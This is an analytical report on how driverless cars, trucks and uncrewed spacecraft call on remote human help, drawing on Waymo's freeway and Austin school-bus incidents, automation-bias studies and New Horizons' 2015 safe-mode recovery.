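While it waits, a vehicle can keep driving, slow down, stop where it is or pull over. Waymo's cars often get past the obstacle on their own before a person answers. If a car has to stay stopped, the software needs to keep track of why the car stopped.

One of Waymo's cars failed to do this in May 2026, at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic by hand. According to the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's report on the later recall, *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, the car recognised the officer's signal and stopped at the line. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. When the junction ahead cleared, the car drove on without a new signal and collided with a vehicle that had been out of view. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November. No remote agent was involved, but a car waiting for one to answer by radio could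 make the same mistake if it treated the lack of a reply as permission to go.

The connection can also fail. Waymo says its cars can then continue safely until they find a suitable place to pull over, and Zoox's robotaxis can pull over without help. Motional's software moves the taxi to a safe position, or keeps it in one, and brings it to a controlled stop. Nuro says only that the vehicle will "come to a safe state". Tesla did not tell Markey what a car does if the link drops while someone is driving it remotely.

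Companies also have backups for their human operators. If one of Waymo's centres has an outage, software reassigns its work to another. Zoox says it has several centres in case one is disrupted, for example by a fire drill. After a collision, an alert should reach a Waymo operator in about 100 milliseconds, but the car is designed to pull over whether or not anyone confirms that it hit something.

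All of these fallbacks are meant to end in a minimal risk condition, but the term sets no minimum standard for where the vehicle stops. A stable, stopped car could qualify whether it is on a quiet side street or in the middle lane of a freeway.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated driving, argues that the standard needs such a floor. He had spent four years asking SAE for one when Waymo's cars blocked junctions during the San Francisco blackout. If a car keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for remote assistance, he argues, it belongs at Level 4. If it merely stops in a live lane where a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3 is arguably the better classification.

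At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over when alerted. A robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat, so classifying it as Level 3 would mean it depends on a human fallback it doesn't have. At most companies, remote assistants can't fill that role because they can only advise.

The companies' letters in effect deny that their vehicles work this way. They say the ADS performs the whole driving task throughout and can reach a safe stop without anyone's help. If that is true in practice, a missing answer only causes a delay, which is how Level 4 should work. But the software doesn't always use this ability. In San Francisco, the ADS was in charge of cars that could have pulled over, but it left them in the way at dark junctions while they waited for confirmation.

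Smith's comparison with human drivers allows for ordinary hesitation. A careful person might stop for several seconds at a dark junction, but would not wait two minutes for a phone call. A time limit would therefore be one way to set the minimum standard. After, say, 15 seconds without an answer, the vehicle would have to proceed or get out of the lane.

Markey's office makes a different objection, that the fallback assumes the vehicle can get off the road without the guidance it has just asked for. This is a serious problem when the vehicle must pull over on the same stretch of road it asked about. A taxi that cannot tell which lane the cones close may also be unable to tell which side is safe to stop on. But the office goes too far in treating a stop after a lost connection as proof that the vehicle relies on human guidance. Motional says it stops its taxis partly to keep track of its fleet,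 which a company might reasonably want even if the taxi could have finished the trip alone.

Smith adds that the event that prompts vehicles to request help can also cut their link to the assistants. A power cut that darkens the traffic lights may also take down the local mobile network, and then adding assistants would not help. Smith has also seen stopped robotaxis block each other, so an assistant may have to free them in a particular order, which is hard if the software handles each vehicle's request separately.

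### Driverless trucks

A driverless truck spends most of its trip at speeds where stopping in the lane is dangerous. It also needs a long distance to stop, which limits how long it can wait for advice about something ahead:

time to answer = (distance at which it detects the problem − stopping distance) / speed

A vehicle's stopping distance is v² / 2a, where v is its speed in metres per second and a is its braking rate. Suppose a truck at 65 mph detects a blocked lane 400 metres ahead and brakes at a moderate 2 metres per second squared. It needs 211 metres to stop, so it can travel another 189 metres before braking, which gives a person 6.5 seconds to answer. If the truck were already down to 45 mph, it would need only 101 metres to stop and could wait 15 seconds. Braking twice as hard from 65 mph would give the person about 10 seconds, but at the risk of a collision from behind.

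An assistant who has to read an unfamiliar scene may well need longer than any of these times, even without a queue. Aurora therefore requires that its trucks never depend on an answer for safety. Interiano told Markey that if a specialist does not respond to a truck's request, for whatever reason, the ADS would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. In terms of the ask-or-act rule, an answer can spare Aurora the losses from a delay, d, but the company does not count on it to prevent the harm, L.

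The same requirement has to cover places with no signal. At 65 mph, a truck takes a little over nine minutes to cross a ten-mile gap in mobile coverage, during which it cannot contact anyone for help. If it pulls over there, it may be unable to report its location, and a specialist cannot help it leave. A sensible design might have the truck request information about known roadworks before it enters the gap, or continue to the far side at reduced speed if that is safe. Aurora told Markey that it plans for network disruptions but gave no details.

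A truck also needs somewhere to pull off. Many bridges have no usable shoulder, and roadworks often close the shoulder elsewhere, so a truck may have nowhere to stop just where it is most likely to need advice. The next exit may be miles ahead, past whatever the truck could not interpret. Aurora's requirement is the right one, but the company has published nothing that shows how often its trucks can meet it.

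A truck stopped on the shoulder is still a hazard to others. US rules require the driver to put out warning devices within ten minutes. On a divided highway, these go about 10, 100 and 200 feet behind the truck. A driverless truck has no one to place them. In the autumn of 2026, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking, granted an exemption that lets Level 4 trucks use warning beacons mounted on the cab instead. According to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026), the Truck Safety Coalition called the exemption a "hall pass", and the president of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, a truckers' group, said that relaxed standards for the industry should alarm everyone who uses the highway.

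The beacon starts flashing at once, and nobody has to walk along a freeway in the dark to set it up. But it sits at the front of the vehicle, ahead of a long trailer, and the farthest triangle gives drivers at 65 mph about two seconds' more warning. A high flashing light probably makes up for that on a straight road, though it might not if the vehicle has stopped beyond a bend or the crest of a hill.

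Driverless freight was still small in late 2026, but Aurora planned to put another 200 driverless trucks into operation by the end of the year and to have 30,000 on US highways by 2030, according to Land Line. California had also opened its roads to driverless trucks, under rules described in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

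At that scale, even rare stops would happen every day. If 30,000 trucks each drove 500 miles a day and had to stop on the shoulder once every 100,000 miles on average, there would be 150 such stops a day. The mileage and the rate are guesses, but they show why it matters as much whether a truck is safe while stopped as whether it can stop.

### Waymo's freeway suspension

Waymo began offering public rides on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Before the launch, one of its engineering directors warned that collisions are more severe at freeway speeds and that roadworks and police activity can look different on freeways, as Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. Roadworks and police activity had both caused trouble within a year.

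Waymo described the first incidents in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In six events in Phoenix in April 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area passed between cones into lanes where construction was under way. According to the filing, the automated driving system either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

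Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, described the experience in CBS News' *San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo*. As the lanes merged, the car accelerated down the closed lane for roughly 20 seconds with police in pursuit. Slade put its speed at 70 mph, at which it would have covered more than 600 metres. "No one was picking up," he said. A Waymo representative came on the line only after the car had left the freeway and pulled over in a residential street.

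Waymo stopped its freeway service the next day and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. It changed the software to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight and slow down when the car might be in one. It also made changes to "enable more Remote Assistance capability" if a car enters a freeway construction zone. According to the filing, freeway operations began to resume on 25 June, though SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) dates the announcement of the public service's return to the end of July.

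The fix did not last. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, highway patrol officers were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco so debris could be cleared, and a Waymo car tried to get past them, briefly using the shoulder. According to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*, officers blocked the car with their vehicles, and it then stayed behind them with the other traffic.

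Waymo tightened the limits on where its cars could drive that same day, but three more entered a closed lane on 9 November. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. No one was hurt in the closed-lane incidents and the cars hit nothing, but the DMV called the operations an "imminent hazard" because the cars kept entering places where people were working. The November entries came after Waymo's corrective work and despite an earlier restriction, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

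In their public statements on the November incidents, neither the DMV nor Waymo mentioned a request for remote assistance, an agent's answer or a delay, and neither did the press. Agents may still have been involved, for instance in getting cars out of the closed lanes, but nothing published suggests that the cars entered those lanes because of bad advice or a slow reply.

The causes Waymo gave for the spring incidents suggest why the cars might never have requested help. If the ADS does not recognise a construction zone, it has no trigger for a request. If it swerves between cones to avoid another hazard, it is making the kind of immediate decision that Waymo says remote assistance was not designed for. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, said in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) that an automated vehicle can identify everything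 on the road and still miss the context. A remote assistant could supply that context, but only if the car requests it.

The extra remote assistance in the June recall can help only after a car has entered the construction zone and something has revealed the mistake. During a five-second response, a car travels 145 metres at 65 mph but only 56 metres at 25 mph. The instruction to slow down in a suspected construction zone therefore probably does more for safety than the remote agent, and it also makes the agent's advice more useful. But the car slows down only if the ADS identifies a possible construction zone. If the ADS mistakes a closed lane for an open one, keeping up speed would seem safer, because stopping in an open freeway lane would be dangerous.

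On 19 November, Waymo filed a second recall for closed freeway lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles. Waymo had no permanent remedy by the end of the month. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the company kept testing on freeways, with a trained specialist behind the wheel of each car.

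## How machine and human come to rely on each other too much

Waymo's cars may have entered closed freeway lanes without asking anyone, but a car that does ask can still go wrong if it follows a mistaken answer. Over-reliance means trusting a partner, human or machine, more than its reliability justifies. With on-demand assistance, the human and the machine can each rely too much on the other.

The ADS may defer to a wrong human answer even when it had been handling the scene correctly. The human agent may accept the vehicle's question or proposed plan without checking that it fits the street. Engineers and managers may also rely on human help instead of fixing the software, because a problem that an agent clears in 30 seconds may not look like a fault. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, deferred to a wrong answer, and the incident also raises questions about how the company used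 its agents.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7.55 am on 12 January, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up pupils. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the bus was flashing its red lights and had extended both stop arms, the hinged signs on the driver's side. An empty Waymo car was approaching from the opposite direction on the undivided street, in daylight and clear weather. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a bus showing these signals. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop.

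Three cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by on the Waymo's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone.

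The NTSB has not explained the agent's answer. The Waymo car was across a turning lane and a traffic lane from the bus, and the three cars that passed in that traffic lane may have briefly hidden the bus's lights or arms from view. The agent might also have seen one driver after another pass the bus and assumed that it wasn't loading.

The account was still preliminary in September 2026. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that the investigation would likely take 12 to 14 months, so a finding of probable cause may not come before early 2027. The investigators have also added another case, from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

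The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the agent held a US driving licence, since Waymo requires its agents in the Philippines to hold only a local one. This agent was in Michigan, so neither overseas staffing nor the longer signal delay from abroad explains the mistake. The agent probably had a US licence, though the NTSB does not mention it. A driving test would not have helped much, because the agent only had to say what the bus was doing, which did not require knowing Texas law. Overseas staffing may still matter for questions that depend on local rules.

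### Advice that the car could not check

Waymo assured Markey that its ADS can reject a suggestion, but in Austin the car acted on an answer that was wrong and unsafe. The assurance is still literally true, since being able to reject suggestions doesn't mean rejecting every unsafe one, but anyone relying on it would expect the ADS to reject an answer that leads the car to drive past a loading school bus.

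The most likely explanation is that the onboard checks test for collisions. If an agent proposes a path through a parked van, the ADS can detect the van and reject the path. In Austin the lane ahead was clear, but a child might have stepped out from in front of the bus. The main warning of that danger was the bus's signals, which the agent had just reported as off. A wrong answer of this kind also removes the information the ADS would need to reject it.

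In at least one earlier case, in January 2024, a Waymo car drove through a red light after a remote operator gave it an incorrect command. A moped rider who had a green light fell and slid, apparently in reaction. Nobody reported an injury. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman uses the case to argue that much of what the industry calls advice is really a driving decision. His other examples include reading a police officer's gestures, judging whether a vague shape is a person, and deciding whether a car may move after a crash that might have involved a pedestrian. In his view, a computer driver that accepts bad advice is at fault for accepting it. That seems right as a design principle, because a company cannot count the onboard check as a safeguard and then blame only the remote operator when the check misses an error.

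An ADS could treat an answer as evidence to combine with its own observations. Suppose that before asking, it put the chance of active signals at q. An agent answers "No" with probability m when the signals are on and with probability s when they are off. After a "No", the chance that the signals are on is

q × m / (q × m + (1 − q) × s)

If the software was 90 per cent sure and agents are wrong one time in 20, this chance is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or 32 per cent. If agents are wrong only one time in 100, it is about 8 per cent. If the software was only 50 per cent sure and agents are wrong one time in 20, it is 5 per cent. None of these figures is low enough to justify passing when the car can wait until the bus leaves. The confidence levels and error rates here are invented, and Waymo has not published how confident its software was.

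### Answering without context

A driver approaching the bus would have seen it slow down and perhaps noticed children at the kerb, but the agent started with a stationary scene and a question. Rewinding the video takes time, and Waymo measures its agents partly on speed.

Most research on how fast people regain control is about drivers already in the car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviews these studies and finds an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. People took longer if they had been doing something mentally demanding. A remote agent would probably take longer than these drivers, because the agent has not been travelling along the road and may have spent the previous minute dealing with traffic in another city. The studies also measure how soon a driver takes over, which can happen before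 the driver understands the scene.

The question itself can mislead. The one in Austin combined whether the vehicle was a school bus with whether its signals were active, so "no" could mean that it was some other kind of bus, that it was a school bus with its signals off, or that the agent could not see any signals. A narrow question also directs the agent's attention to what the software has flagged as important, so the agent may miss the same hazards the software missed and was relying on the agent to catch. For example, an agent asked which lane the cones close may answer correctly but overlook a fire hose lying across the open lane.

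The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. A remote agent faces a similar choice if approving the vehicle's plan takes one click and drawing a better path takes several.

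The vehicle's plan is also usually good. An agent who answers requests for five hours of a shift, at 30 seconds each, handles 600. If one proposal in 100,000 is dangerous, the agent will see a dangerous one about once every 167 shifts. On-demand assistance removes the empty hours of watching that the vigilance experiments studied, but it can still leave the agent looking for a rare signal, now one bad proposal among tens of thousands of good ones.

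### How strong the bias is

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. The evidence for it is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online participants on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts worked on tasks from their own jobs. Remote agents are trained for their task and can lose their certification over a mistake, so they may resist the bias better than the online participants did.

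People can also trust a machine too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the United States Military Academy with the general public. Participants identified what they were shown, then received a recommendation from an AI system. The rate of switching to a wrong recommendation was 9.0 per cent in one group and 3.9 per cent in the other. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice. The experiment did not test whether people overlook a danger that the machine fails to mention. An agent who answers a narrow question can also make that error.

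The experiment closest to an agent's real work comes from the German Aerospace Center. In *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation*, Schrank, Kaas and colleagues (2026) asked 37 experienced drivers to act as remote assistants for a shuttle bus. The bus had stopped at a junction where the traffic signal had failed, and it needed permission to turn left across two lanes of oncoming traffic. In each of 24 trials, participants watched for a gap and pressed a button. Fog cut visibility to 25 metres in half the trials, and in half the display used the vehicle's sensor data to draw boxes around relevant road users.

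Schrank and colleagues report effect sizes as η², the share of the variation in a result that is associated with one factor. By convention, 0.01 is small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large.

| Result | Effect of fog | Effect of boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | More (0.06) | Fewer (0.05) |
| Self-rated awareness of the situation | Lower (0.21) | Higher (0.17) |
| Mental workload | Higher (0.14) | Lower (0.05) |
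| Decision time | No significant effect | Longer (0.02) |

The boxes helped most in fog, where they brought performance close to clear-weather levels. Schrank and colleagues conclude that deciding quickly reduced safety, and advise against giving remote assistants time-critical tasks or time limits. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than they suggest. The boxes made people both slower and safer, but possibly for separate reasons. A bird's-eye camera view led to faster decisions than a view from behind the vehicle, without a significant change in collisions. The participants also knew that nobody would get hurt, which may have made them bolder than a working agent.

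None of the twelve conditions included a missing box. A person who has learned that the display marks everyone in the fog may stop looking for people it misses. A missing box would be harder to notice the more reliable the boxes usually are. In the Tempe crash, the ADS never classified the woman as a pedestrian, so a display based on its labels might have left her unmarked.

In *Driving Through the Network*, Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026) had 25 people drive a simulated car remotely with extra delays of 100 or 300 milliseconds and video at two levels of compression. Longer delays and poorer video each increased the operators' load and modestly worsened their driving. People drove at practically the same speed with 300 milliseconds of extra delay as under the best conditions, but only with the better video. Delay matters less for agents who advise a vehicle instead of driving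 it, but video quality probably matters at least as much, because an agent may have to tell from a compressed picture whether a small red light is flashing.

### When human help replaces a repair

Waymo told CBS News that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week. If 1,000 of these led to a question and each answer took 30 seconds, the company would need a little over eight hours of agents' time a week. That costs far less than months of engineering, so a manager who looked only at the labour bill would have little reason to fix the software. But if one answer in 100 were wrong, the cars would receive ten wrong answers about school buses every week, and 100 a week once the fleet was ten times larger.

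Waymo tried to fix the problem with a software update, which it completed in November 2025, and filed a recall the next month. By then, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), the Austin school district had documented 19 illegal passes. In one, a pupil had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were picking up and dropping off pupils, but Waymo refused. The encounter on East Oltorf Street happened about two months after the update.

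On 9 November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a query into whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the violations happened after Waymo finished the update. NHTSA describes a defect that could make cars pass a bus after slowing or stopping, which matches what the car did on 12 January. NHTSA has not said how many of the other cars had asked an agent. If several had, Waymo would have needed to correct its agents' answers as well as its software.

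Waymo says it has received no citations over school buses since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and citations depend on somebody recording the car. Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most reports come from Austin because buses there carry enforcement cameras.

Koopman also lists measures Waymo could have taken while it worked on a repair, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using online bus-tracking software to keep away from stops. Waymo would have spent money or lost fares, but these measures would not have required an agent to read the lights correctly. Waymo was changing its software over the same months, so it would be unfair to conclude that it was using its agents in place of a repair. The question to the agent may even have been one of the precautions. Agents' answers can also help engineers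 improve the software, as Motional's experience with parked obstacles suggests. Publishing how many questions of each type a fleet sends per mile could help show whether a company is repairing a fault or relying on agents instead. If the company is fixing the fault, that number should fall.

### Remedies and what they cost

A better question would make some mistakes harder to make. The car could have asked the agent to mark every flashing light and extended sign in the picture, or to describe what the bus was doing. Even an agent who marks nothing has had to look, and the ADS can compare the marks with what its own cameras detected. Agents can also give open guidance about routes. In *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), 23 people helped automated vehicles at road works using path planning, trajectory guidance and waypoint guidance, with up to four vehicles requesting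 help at once.

Open questions take longer to answer, which can greatly lengthen waits at a busy centre. In the earlier example of ten assistants and 900 requests an hour, raising the average handling time from 30 to 36 seconds increases utilisation from 75 to 90 per cent and the average wait from 3.7 to 24 seconds. A company would do better to keep open questions for situations where a wrong answer could injure someone, and to use yes-or-no questions for matters such as whether a car's cabin is clean.

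Agents could also form their own view before seeing the machine's. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists who estimate percentages from tissue images, uses this order to measure how far an AI prediction pulls people away from their first estimate:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − first| + |final − AI|)

A pathologist who first says 20 per cent, sees an AI prediction of 40 and settles on 35 has moved 15 of the 20 points towards the AI's figure, a reliance of 0.75. The scale runs from 0 for someone who ignores the AI to 1 for someone who adopts its figure. A fleet operator could measure reliance the same way by having agents draw a path before they see the one the ADS proposes. The extra step would lengthen every session that used it. People who have already committed to an answer may also reject good proposals, as participants in *What is Human in Judgment?* often did,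 and rejecting a safe plan leaves the vehicle in the road.

The machine can also withhold its suggestion when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with hospital clinicians. Withholding suggestions reduced the harm from wrong AI predictions overall but increased false negatives, in which a clinician misses a condition that is present. Perhaps some clinicians took a missing prediction to mean that nothing was wrong. An agent helping a vehicle might similarly see no warning on the display and assume that the road is clear.

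The ADS could require two agents to agree before the vehicle does something that nobody can undo, such as passing a stopped school bus or moving after a collision with a pedestrian. If each agent is wrong one time in 100, both would be wrong one time in 10,000 if their errors were independent, but they see the same video. If half of all errors come from something any viewer would misread, such as a light hidden behind another car, both will be wrong about one time in 200. The second agent would catch more errors if the system showed them a different camera angle and hid the first agent's answer. If one request in 50 needs a second opinion, the workload rises by 2 per cent, though the vehicle has to wait for the slower of the two answers.

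The system could measure how often agents are wrong by occasionally sending them a recorded scene with a known answer, presented as a live request. With 70 agents on duty around the clock in nine-hour shifts, five tests per shift would produce about 930 tests a day and use less than half a per cent of the agents' time. Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 cases without an error, which the centre could collect in a little over three days. An individual agent would need 600 shifts to see as many, so the tests would measure the centre's error rate much better than any one agent's.

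Tests might also improve performance, because people miss fewer signals when signals come more often. They only work if agents cannot recognise them, and the system should stop sending them when real vehicles are queuing. They would also have to include difficult scenes, such as a school bus with its stop arm hidden by traffic, because results from clear pictures would not show how well agents handle these.

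Onboard checks work on every answer, but the ADS needs information that does not come from the agent. For a school bus, this could be a bus timetable, the map position of a regular stop, or the fact that a large yellow vehicle has stopped in a traffic lane. The drawback is that the ADS will sometimes overrule an agent who is right. A car that will not pass a broken-down bus may block a lane for an hour, and during San Francisco's blackout many cautious cars blocked lanes at once. A sensible rule would require much stronger evidence to pass a school bus than to drive around a skip.

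### What Waymo's crash record can show

These mistakes seem to be rare, and the service has a good overall record. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November. An earlier version of the analysis, covering less than half as many miles, showed 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer with injured pedestrians. According to NPR, analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported Waymo's claim that its cars are safer than human drivers.

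The comparison covers the whole service, including the software, the remote agents, the roadside teams and Waymo's choice of where to drive, so the total already reflects any mistakes the agents made over those miles. This is good evidence that riding in or walking near a Waymo car is safer, on average, than being in or near a human-driven one, and that wrong answers from agents have not cancelled out the benefit.

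We cannot tell from the published total whether the agents make the service safer, because it includes no comparison with the same cars driving without them. Suppose human drivers would have had four injury crashes per million miles, or 1,080 over 270 million miles. An 82 per cent reduction leaves about 194. That total is consistent with bad advice having caused ten of those crashes, or with good advice having prevented 100 others. In the first case, perfect advice would have raised the reduction only to 83 per cent. In the second, the reduction without any agents would have been about 73 per cent.

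An injury count also leaves out near misses. The car on East Oltorf Street hurt nobody, and neither did the cars in closed freeway lanes that Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* lists among the reasons for California's ban. A driver with an excellent average can still be bad at one thing. Waymo told CBS News it was confident that its cars did better around school buses than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin before the district reduced the number, but Koopman roughly estimates that the cars were perhaps ten times worse.

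The difference depends on how much of the driving near those buses Waymo's cars did. They received at least two dozen citations in about half a school year, or roughly 50 a year. Compared with 10,000, that would match the human rate if Waymo's cars drove one in every 200 miles driven near the district's buses. Koopman's estimate would be right if they drove one in every 2,000. Waymo did not give its share of those miles to support its claim.

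## How uncrewed spacecraft call for attention from Earth

A spacecraft coasting between planets sends home readings of its temperatures, voltages and fuel, and nearly all of them show that nothing is wrong. Engineers traditionally collect and study these readings daily or several times a week. *Lessons Learned During Implementation and Early Operations of the DS1 Beacon Monitor*, by Sherwood, Wyatt and colleagues, reports that this routine takes up engineers' hours and time on the few antennas that can pick up a distant spacecraft. Some mission teams therefore let their spacecraft run unwatched for days or weeks and rely on onboard software to keep them safe and to signal when they need attention.

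### What continuous watching would use up

NASA communicates with distant spacecraft through the Deep Space Network, a set of 14 large antennas in California, Spain and Australia. As the Earth turns, any given spacecraft stays in view of at least one site. More than 40 missions share the antennas, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Revitalizing the Deep Space Network to Support NASA’s Growing Space Exploration Program*. If the network divided its time equally and never closed an antenna for repair, each mission would get 8.4 hours a day. Some missions need several antennas at once, including Voyager 1, which was launched in 1977 and now needs five.

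*Audit of NASA's Deep Space Network* (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2023) found that demand for time on the network exceeded supply by as much as 40 per cent at times. Over five years, missions received between 8,500 and 15,000 fewer hours than they requested. Spacecraft with people on board come first, but NASA has no priority list for the rest, so mission managers negotiate with one another months in advance.

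During Artemis I, an uncrewed test flight around the Moon in 2022, close attention to one spacecraft left less antenna time for others. The flight used more than 900 antenna hours on NASA's Deep Space Network in 25 days, equivalent to one and a half antennas working around the clock. OODA Loop reports that science missions lost 1,585 hours in the same period, including 185 for the James Webb Space Telescope. Ars Technica's *After nearly breaking, NASA's Deep Space Network "worked well" on Artemis II* (2026) reported that the network coped better when Artemis II carried astronauts around the Moon in April 2026.

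Tracking costs for Deep Space 1, a probe that NASA launched in 1998 to test new technology, give a rough, dated idea of what antenna time costs. *Beacon Monitor Operations Experiment*, by DeCoste, Finley and colleagues, reports figures that work out to about $608 an hour. At that rate, a year of continuous tracking would have cost $5.3 million, not including pay for people to read the data. Whole missions cost far more to operate. *LLMSat* (Maranto, 2024) cites $283 million for nine years of OSIRIS-REx, which collected a sample from an asteroid, or about $31 million a year. Less watching could save only part of that, because operations teams also plan a mission's work and solve its problems.

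### How fault protection works

A spacecraft deals with its own failures through fault protection, a combination of monitoring software and backup hardware. It generally works in five steps:

1. The software detects a fault. It compares sensor readings with preset limits and checks that each computer is still sending a regular signal, known as its heartbeat. A reading usually has to stay outside its limits for a set time, so that one bad sample doesn't set off a response.
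2. It isolates the fault. A very low temperature could mean a cold fuel tank or a broken thermometer, so the software may check several sensors against each other.
3. It responds with a remedy that engineers have prepared, such as resetting a device or switching to a backup.
4. If that does not restore normal operation, or the fault is serious, the spacecraft enters safe mode. It stops its planned work, switches off what it doesn't need, and turns so that it has power and can communicate.
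5. It waits for instructions from Earth.

In this sequence, the software only has to keep the spacecraft alive until people can find out what went wrong. That is usually enough during cruise, because the spacecraft stays on course without steering and there is nothing nearby to hit. The loss from waiting, d in the ask-or-act rule, is then close to zero.

Ion engines are an exception. They push so weakly that they have to run for much of the cruise, and Deep Space 1 would miss its target asteroid if it lost more than a few weeks of thrust. The spacecraft's safe mode, which the team called standby mode, shut the engine down. Sherwood and colleagues pointed out that with one data session a week, the engine might be off for up to a week before anyone knew.

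### New Horizons, ten days from Pluto

New Horizons, the first spacecraft to visit Pluto, went through all five steps on 4 July 2015, ten days before its scheduled closest approach. Most of the times below come from *New Horizons Mission Operations and Encounter Planning* (Bowman, 2023), written by the mission's operations manager. The two times on 4 July marked "at the spacecraft" are calculated from the one-way light time of about 4 hours 25 minutes.

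| US Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 July, 4:21 am | The team starts sending the commands for the flyby |
| About 9:30 am, at the spacecraft | The main computer fails and its signal stops |
| About 10:45 am, at the spacecraft | The backup computer starts transmitting |
| 1:10 pm | The team sees that the commands are arriving |
| 1:54 pm | The team loses contact |
| 3:11 pm | Contact returns, with the spacecraft in safe mode |
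| 10:30 pm | Managers approve a recovery plan |
| 5 July, 3:40 am | The team sends the first recovery commands |
| 6 July, 2:43 am | The team confirms the switch back to the main computer |
| 6 July, about 9:30 am | The team confirms the last recovery steps |
| 7 July, about 8 am, at the spacecraft | The flyby commands start to run |

New Horizons' main computer had been compressing old images while writing new commands to its permanent memory, and could not do both at once. Its heartbeat signal stopped, so the autonomy software put the backup computer in charge. The spacecraft then went into a slow spin, with no commands running. NASA concluded that no hardware or software had failed. The cause was a timing flaw in the commands sent from Earth, and fault protection had kept the spacecraft safe.

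Unusually, controllers were monitoring New Horizons when it switched to its backup computer. By the time they lost the signal, the spacecraft had been transmitting from that computer for about three hours. They could not have helped with the switch, but they could begin the recovery at once.

Even at this distance, the team's work during the recovery took longer than a signal's round trip. A signal to Pluto and back took just under nine hours. After contact returned, the team needed twelve and a half hours to diagnose the fault, agree on a plan, and prepare and test the first commands.

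The engineers had good reason to work slowly. According to Nautilus' *How NASA's Mission to Pluto Was Nearly Lost*, an extract from a book by David Grinspoon and the mission's lead scientist, Alan Stern, the reboot had erased the flyby commands from the main computer, along with supporting files that the team had been sending since December. Nobody had ever switched New Horizons from its backup computer back to its main one in flight. A wrong command would have delayed the recovery by at least another nine hours, so the engineers rehearsed every step on a simulator. They had two simulators because Stern had worried years earlier about depending on one. With only one, the recovery would have taken days longer, according to the extract.

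Bowman's team found time for four exchanges of commands and confirmations before the flyby sequence had to start. They used three and kept one in reserve. Bowman dates the last recovery steps to the morning of 6 July, nearly a day before the deadline, but according to the extract, the team finished four hours before it.

To save time, Stern gave up all the science planned for those days. Lakdawalla (2015), in *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event*, reports that the mission lost 30 of the 496 observations remaining until the end of the close approach. Later observations from closer range made up for all of them except a final search for small moons, which would have been several times as sensitive as the previous one.

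### When a spacecraft cannot afford to stop

The same fault on 14 July would have ruined the mission if New Horizons had responded in the same way. Bowman's team expected to need about four days to recover from a fault they had not seen before, but the most valuable part of the flyby lasted 22 hours, and the spacecraft could not slow down or come back.

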